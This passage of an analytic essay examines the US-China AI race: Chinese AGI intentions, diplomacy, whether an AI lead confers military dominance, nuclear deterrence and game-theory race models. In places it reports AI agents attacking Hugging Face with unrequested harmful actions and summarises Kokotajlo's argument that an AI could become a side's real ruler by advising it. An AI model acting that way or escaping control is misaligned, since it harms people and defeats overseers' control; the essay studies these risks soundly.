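He counters the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He rejects the third because unregulated AI would give hostile states and terrorists better tools for propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might eventually produce AGI that nobody can control. If every country removes its safeguards because the others might, all of them end up less safe.

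If rivals catch up in months, as he argues, a country gains little from giving up safety for speed, but it could also lose its lead in months if it slows down. The 9% and 2% figures are also based on test scores, and a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in ability. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

The evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from environmental regulation. A review that Abiri cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged cleaner inventions. This is stronger evidence that good regulation does little harm to competitiveness than that it speeds up innovation.

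How long a country can keep its lead under safety rules depends on how much the rules slow it down. Suppose a country leads by six months and its safety rules make a year's progress take thirteen months. If its rival keeps going at full speed, the leader loses one month of its lead every thirteen months, so the lead lasts six and a half years. If the rules instead halve the leader's speed, the lead is gone in one year. A testing requirement like the one in SB 1047 would probably be closer to the first case, but its opponents spoke as if it were the second. An advocate of racing can reply that even a small delay is dangerous if the leading AI systems help build their successors, because the leader's advantage might then grow by itself.

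### Sincerity and Chinese capability

An argument can be true even if its advocates profit from it. British aircraft makers welcomed Churchill's warnings about German air power in the 1930s, but that did not make the warnings wrong. Some of the people who make the argument about AI also believed it before they had anything to sell. Transformer accepts that some advocates have genuine and legitimate concerns. Jason Matheny, who helped to prepare the chip controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

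China's progress in AI was also real. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) told China's legislators that an Oxford report had rated the country's AI capabilities at about half of America's, and that one ranking had no Chinese company in its top ten for AI chips. Six years later, China's DeepSeek released V3, a model that reportedly performed about as well as leading American systems and cost much less to train. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team used an open Chinese model.

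Americans also have reason to worry about what the Chinese government might do with better AI. The Ideas Letter describes how the authorities in Xinjiang, before modern AI was available, combined facial recognition, phone tracking and biometric records in a system that sorted people for detention or surveillance. By some estimates, they detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people.

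These facts make it reasonable to fear a large Chinese lead, but they do not show that China is trying to reach AGI first, or that any particular American regulation would let it do so.

### A historic opportunity

Chinese officials have mostly described AI as an opportunity the country must not miss. Xi has called it a strategic technology that will decide whether China can benefit from the new industrial revolution. Gao quotes this in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The implication is that missing the opportunity would repeat what Xi says happened to the Qing. The Ideas Letter traces this thinking further back, to Kang Youwei, a reformer forced into exile in 1898, who argued that Europe's strength came from its material power, not its philosophy.

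Chinese writers also use the language of competition. Gao calls AI a "strategic high ground in great power competition" and says that the countries that lead in it will have more influence over international affairs. Like the American advocates, he had an interest in the matter, because he directed Pengcheng Laboratory, which partnered with Huawei and was under American trade restrictions.

Tan's 2018 lecture was more cautious. Tan, a computer scientist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the legislators that China had a "major historical opportunity" in AI. But he also said that research on general AI was only beginning, and that human-level intelligence was a distant goal to be approached in realistic stages. He complained that local governments and investors had rushed into AI after a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wanted more basic research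 because China published the most AI papers in the world but ranked 34th in how often other researchers cited them.

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about how industry, farming, health care, education and government should use AI. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. On this evidence, the Chinese government is trying to win something closer to Ding's race than to Amodei's.

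### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Many specialists on China think the country is not racing to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Party leaders treat AI as a tool for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because they lack chips. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project, as Transformer points out, and a serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would probably have to. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so official statements are easy to misread in either direction.

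William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET read the evidence differently. They have argued from Chinese scientific papers and plans that China is seriously pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly through research on brains and on robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, counting the chips in Chinese data centres would miss much of the effort. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

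The evidence has also shifted since the AI+ plan. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China's government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI (AGI) but doesn't commit to any particular approach. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

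The disagreement is partly about whether "China" means its companies or its government. Several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, with much less money than their American rivals. The government supports them, but most of its publicly documented effort has gone into adoption. Sheehan's account fits the official documents better, but those documents cannot rule out a secret programme, and the government could change course quickly if it believed AGI was close. Belfield's advice about the German bomb, to keep checking whether the rival is racing, applies here too.

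### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

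The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives at least as much attention to inequality between countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the venture capital. He or she blames "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States above all, for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that this has destroyed the trust needed for joint work on military AI and risk assessment. The essay does not call for slower development. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

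Chinese concern about losing control of AI predated the November essay. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. The essay is therefore evidence against the common American assumption that China would ignore safety in a race. It is also convenient for Beijing, because it makes American chip controls look like an obstacle to safety.

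### Amodei's change of pace

By then Amodei had revised his own version of the race. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had worked together on harmful actions nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

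Amodei kept the entente's main aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and still supports export controls alongside talks with China. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use their lead to shape the world. By 2026 he also wanted them to use some of that lead to make AI safer.

Critics attacked Amodei's position from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the race argument against him. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked what leading in AI meant, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race and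 preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved the existing order might benefit the company. But Amodei was also asking for rules that would bind his own company, which Zuckerberg had not done in 2018.

Trump answered the day after Amodei's first essay appeared. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

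### Rivals who talk

Meanwhile, Trump's officials were negotiating with China. The two governments had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who supported the talks partly because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Even someone who believes in the race could support the talks for that reason.

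Xi visited Washington in late September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the same week Trump told the United Nations he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. With Trump beside him, Xi then said that AI should remain "always under human control". China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in 2024.

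The summit produced plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's new name for it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel makes a race less dangerous but doesn't end it. Washington and Moscow kept building missiles for decades after they opened their hotline in 1963.

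China was building its own coalition. In July it had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House accepted that companies in a race still need safeguards, so the accord does not fit the simplest version of the Regulation Sacrifice. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators, but it made none of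 them mandatory.

Trump's position on China kept changing. Three days after the accord, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of decision but is vaguer. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work.

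## Would falling behind in AI be like the historical cases?

Japan had fifteen years between Perry's arrival and the fall of the shogunate, and Britain had decades to adjust after the United States overtook it. The people who worry most about AI think a country that fell behind would have far less time, because AI could speed up progress in every other technology, including weapons.

### A century of military progress in ten years

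Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of this case in June 2024. He expected AI companies to automate their own research and soon have the equivalent of billions of scientists, each smarter than any human. He argued that if those scientists worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories could mass-produce the results.

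He used the Gulf War as an example. He estimated that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology, and noted that the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If AI brings ten years of military progress every year, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would create an equally wide gap. He thought a few months might be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which he believed would hold even against rivals with nuclear weapons.

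A leader might also use its AI to stop others from catching up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might respond to a rival's superintelligence, describes a leader that interferes with its adversaries' AI projects while building an economic and then a military advantage. Earlier leaders found it very hard to hold others back. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but manufacturers in Europe and the United States had copied much of it long before then.

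The Gulf War shows that a large lead can let one side win a war with very few losses. But the coalition's lead was in weapons that its soldiers already had. American engineers began designing the M1 tank in the early 1970s, and by 1991 the army had used versions of it for a decade. A two-year lead in a laboratory would not have the same effect until the leading country had built the weapons and worked out how to use them. Biddle's simulation also suggests that American losses would have been far higher if Iraq had avoided two basic mistakes. The war is weaker evidence on whether a lead lets one country rule another. Although Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years.

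### The conquistadors as a precedent

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) argues that a much smaller lead might be enough. The paper is about whether an AI system could take power from people, but its argument also applies to states that fall behind. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each had a tiny force, and Kokotajlo considers their technology better than their opponents', though not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

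He thinks the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the conquerors had gained from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés's capture of an emperor, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for decades. An AI with a similar advantage in these skills might not need astonishing new weapons. It could advise one side in a conflict between groups of people and gradually become the real ruler of the winning side.

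Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, arguing that three such conquerors are unlikely to have come from one small region within a few decades by coincidence. But he underestimates how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them survived. Aden and the Mapuche also held out against such expeditions.

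Steel and horses gave the invaders of the Americas more than a modest advantage, and smallpox helped them as well. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this after reading more history. His best reason for withdrawing it is the case of Albuquerque, who had no help from an epidemic, though he also conquered less land than the other invaders.

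The analogy is weaker still for rival states because they are harder to surprise. Atahualpa had never dealt with Europeans before Pizarro took him prisoner, whereas the United States and China watch each other constantly and read each other's research. AI could still produce tactics that nobody has seen before, but the leading country might be the first victim, because its own AI could be in the position of Pizarro's small force. IAPS notes that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both the United States and China.

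### How much is six months worth?

Months and years are a poor measure of how far behind a country is. Suppose that a technology's capability grows at a continuous rate *g*. A country that is *L* years behind has what the leader had *L* years ago, so the leader's capability is higher by a factor of:

exp(*gL*)

The same ratio can come from a long lag in a slow technology or a short lag in a fast one:

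| Technology | Growth | Lag | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| French gunfounding, at Hoffman's estimate | 0.6% a year | 100 years | 1.8 |
| An invented modern technology | 3% a year | 20 years | 1.8 |
| An AI capability that grows fourfold a year (*g* = 1.39) | Fourfold a year | 6 months | 2 |
| The same capability at twice the speed (*g* = 2.77) | Sixteenfold a year | 6 months | 4 |

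The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold each year since about 2010. At that rate, being six months behind leaves a wider gap than being a century behind did in casting cannons.

A lag measured in months can also look fairly stable while the gap in capability widens quickly. Suppose that AI improves fourfold a year in two countries and that one is six months behind, so the leader's AI is twice as capable. The leader then speeds up to a fourfold improvement every six months, while the follower's pace stays the same. A year later the leader's AI is eight times as capable as the follower's, but the lag has grown only from six months to nine.

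### Is AI progress accelerating?

The best evidence that a leader might speed up in this way comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

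METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
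| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but that the results may not carry over to messier real-world work. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

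Doubling the overall speed of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour fourfold only doubles the rate of discovery. Cotra therefore estimates that AI must have sped up researchers' work by four to nine times, and perhaps ten times now that they have used up the easier ideas. She writes that if the acceleration continues to reinforce itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

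Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for the extra computing power a company would buy if its researchers had more ideas to test. His formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times as much labour speeds up progress by only 3.5 times if computing power stays the same, but by ten times if computing power also grows tenfold.

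If having the best AI is enough to drive progress, a country that is behind can keep up by copying it. But if research also needs enormous numbers of chips, a country with few chips could fall further behind even with a perfect copy of the leader's model.

### How far behind are China's models?

The easiest way to measure how far the followers are behind is to look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines a model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177.

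The lag at release has varied but has not clearly grown. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. But if progress at the frontier has sped up, a 64-day lag in 2026 may mean a larger gap in capability than a 71-day lag did in 2024.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures for applying the formula to a real lag. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. In September, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The task length of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

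Any one measure can mislead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed around the abilities that matter at the time. Comparisons of public models also leave out the most advanced ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see without counting its unreleased models. The American lead may therefore be longer than three months, although Chinese companies may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones.

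These lags are much shorter than the ones in Aschenbrenner's argument. Even if AI produced ten years of military progress every year, a lag of 93 days would amount to about two and a half years, not the 20 or 30 he saw in the Gulf War. His comparison holds only if the lag grows several times longer. METR's findings make that more plausible, but the public record does not yet show it.

### Why twice the capability is not twice the power

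AI that can do tasks twice as long does not make an army twice as strong, because the army also needs fuel, ships, explosives and skilled people. If military power were proportional to AI capability raised to the power of 0.2, to take an invented figure, a country with twice the capability would be only about 15% stronger. The ratio of two countries' capabilities can also understate the danger. If finding every enemy submarine takes a certain level of ability, an AI just above that level can find them all when a slightly less capable one can't.

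Countries also take time to turn new ideas into working forces. If the follower's AI is *L* years behind, and the leader needs *A* years to put new AI to military use while the follower needs *B*, the follower's forces are *L* + *B* − *A* years behind. A follower whose AI is six months behind will therefore have the more advanced forces if it needs four years and the leader needs five. This is the military version of Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention.

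The political scientist James Fearon expects such delays to be long. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines an AI that produces brilliant ideas for using drone swarms. People would still have to set up factories, settle disagreements over thousands of small decisions, and change how their armed forces work. He thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country makes its defence industry far more efficient, which depends on government and society as much as on AI.

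Aschenbrenner can reply that robot factories would shorten these delays, first in the leading country. Some weapons barely need factories. For example, a government could start using a new method of breaking into computers within days of developing it.

### Copying the leader

Secrets may leak before a lead becomes decisive, as the atomic bomb's did. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate to the bomb's secrets, and rival teams would stay close behind.

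Aschenbrenner also expected China to steal American methods and models unless the companies greatly improved their security. But theft would help less if AI were improving very quickly, because a stolen model does not improve by itself. At sixteenfold growth a year, a model that matched the leader's six months ago would now be only a quarter as capable. The thief would also need chips to run it, just as the Soviet Union had to build its own plants to make plutonium.

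The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 also shows that a lead does not determine how a country will use it, since the United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical and political restraint. But practical obstacles also mattered. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A country with superintelligence and a robot army might face fewer such obstacles.

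### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an AI lead would end in the conquest of a major power. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that deterrence is a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

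Fearon argues that to change this, AI would have to either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying the weapons would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

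Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each. After a partly successful strike, the surviving weapons could still be used to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give the example of a first strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal. Against 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, it would leave 30.

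The calculation could be misleading if a cyberattack on the command system can disable many launchers at once. Fearon proposes cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks much more strictly and protecting the remaining radio links with codes on paper. He also expects most such damage to be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* adds that some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks.

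Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. An attacker can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

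### Submarines, missiles and time

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon objects that if people may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, they can always invent a threat that no defence could stop. He would rather start with what AI probably could not do, such as predict a general's coin toss. Starting there is a sensible way to plan, but it cannot show that the abilities Aschenbrenner describes are impossible.

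A better reply to Fearon is that AI could make military progress too fast for rivals to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress used to be slow enough for each nuclear power to protect its deterrent in time. If AI let the United States leap decades ahead, its rivals might not have that chance. Navies replace submarines slowly, for example, and the US Navy plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines into the 2080s. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, the first ten years would bring a century's worth of progress in finding submarines. The delays that slow a leader's use of new weapons would also slow its rivals' work on defences against them.

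Some defences are much quicker to prepare. A government can deploy decoys, or keep missile submarines in large lakes where enemy ships cannot hunt them. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon cites, suggests Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, accepts that very fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states adapt.

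Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead of a few months, or for a longer one that rivals can see coming. It is less convincing if one country gains a lead equivalent to decades before the others notice. Even then, its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an untested plan.

A rival's progress may be harder to notice in AI than it was with the bomb. Britain and the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive dust collected by aircraft, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that AI progress leaves no such trace. A lag in nuclear weapons also matters little once a state has a few that can survive an attack. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point, or whether an AI that can defend a country's computers this year would be useless the next.

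### What a nuclear-armed laggard might do

A government that expected to lose its deterrent could act before that happened. This could make falling behind in AI more dangerous for everyone than the historical cases were, because Qing China had no way to threaten London. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, countries would take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, adds that leaders act on what they believe. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore cause a war even if no such strike were possible.

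Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, bases a similar warning on an explanation of war that Fearon himself published in 1995. Suppose two states, a leader and a follower, are dividing something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, so the follower can expect 40 from fighting today. If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, it could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less in a deal, leaving the follower at most 20. The leader might promise to take less, but it would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger, so the follower does better by fighting now.

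The result depends on how much damage a war would do. If the damage to each side were 30, as it might be in a nuclear war or worse, the follower would expect only 20 from fighting now and could get up to 40 by waiting. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage a preventive war as well as a war of conquest, as long as both sides expect them to work. The most dangerous time would be when a government still had its deterrent but expected to lose it soon.

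### Countries without a deterrent

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reassurance does not apply to most countries. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from an opponent that has them. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

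For these countries, falling behind in AI would look more like the historical cases. They would depend on protectors, difficult terrain and the norm against conquest, as weaker states have since 1945. AI may also help them. Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders in conventional war once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit.

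## Does the argument justify racing?

A country that lags in AI may be in danger, but it does not follow that the country should go faster. That conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The rival is racing, or soon will be.
2. Going faster wins or keeps a lead.
3. The leader can turn its lead into security.
4. Haste does not create a greater danger than the lag.

The first three premises are uncertain. Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is racing, the best public Chinese models are only about three months behind, and a lead of a few months would probably not overcome a nuclear deterrent. The last premise is about safety, and researchers have mostly studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do.

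### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

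A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and those wins are now more dangerous by *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

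*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the team takes every precaution. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness harms it less. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Now suppose that every team can see how capable the others are, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its own to just under *s* − Δ. Doing so would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) must keep its safety level at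 or below 0.3 to avoid being overtaken, which means at least a 70% risk of disaster.

Teams that can see a close race therefore cut more corners. These are the risks when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, and if capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 10, the risk falls from 1.3% for two teams to 0.5% for five.

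The model assumes that the first AI settles the contest, that safety always costs speed at the same rate, and that teams choose once and cannot react to one another. People who want to race can hardly object to the first assumption, since their argument relies on it. The surprising result about information depends most on the third assumption.

### When rivals can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI can at full speed, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable, meaning that the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can be stable.

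Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms pace themselves to match it, their profit growth falls by five percentage points. Both are better off pacing if racing carries more than a 5% risk of disaster each year, though each may still be tempted to race while the other paces itself.

Openness makes pacing easier in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their teams could use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Governments can respond when a rival speeds up, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. It models profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

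Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide a little evidence on how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps. The unsafe option brought a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support either of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

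In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the game cannot show what people would do if a disaster would harm both sides.

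### Losing, fighting and losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an American race to superintelligence would carry three risks. The simplest is that the United States might lose. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing now and fear that an American race could provoke it to start. They add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China.

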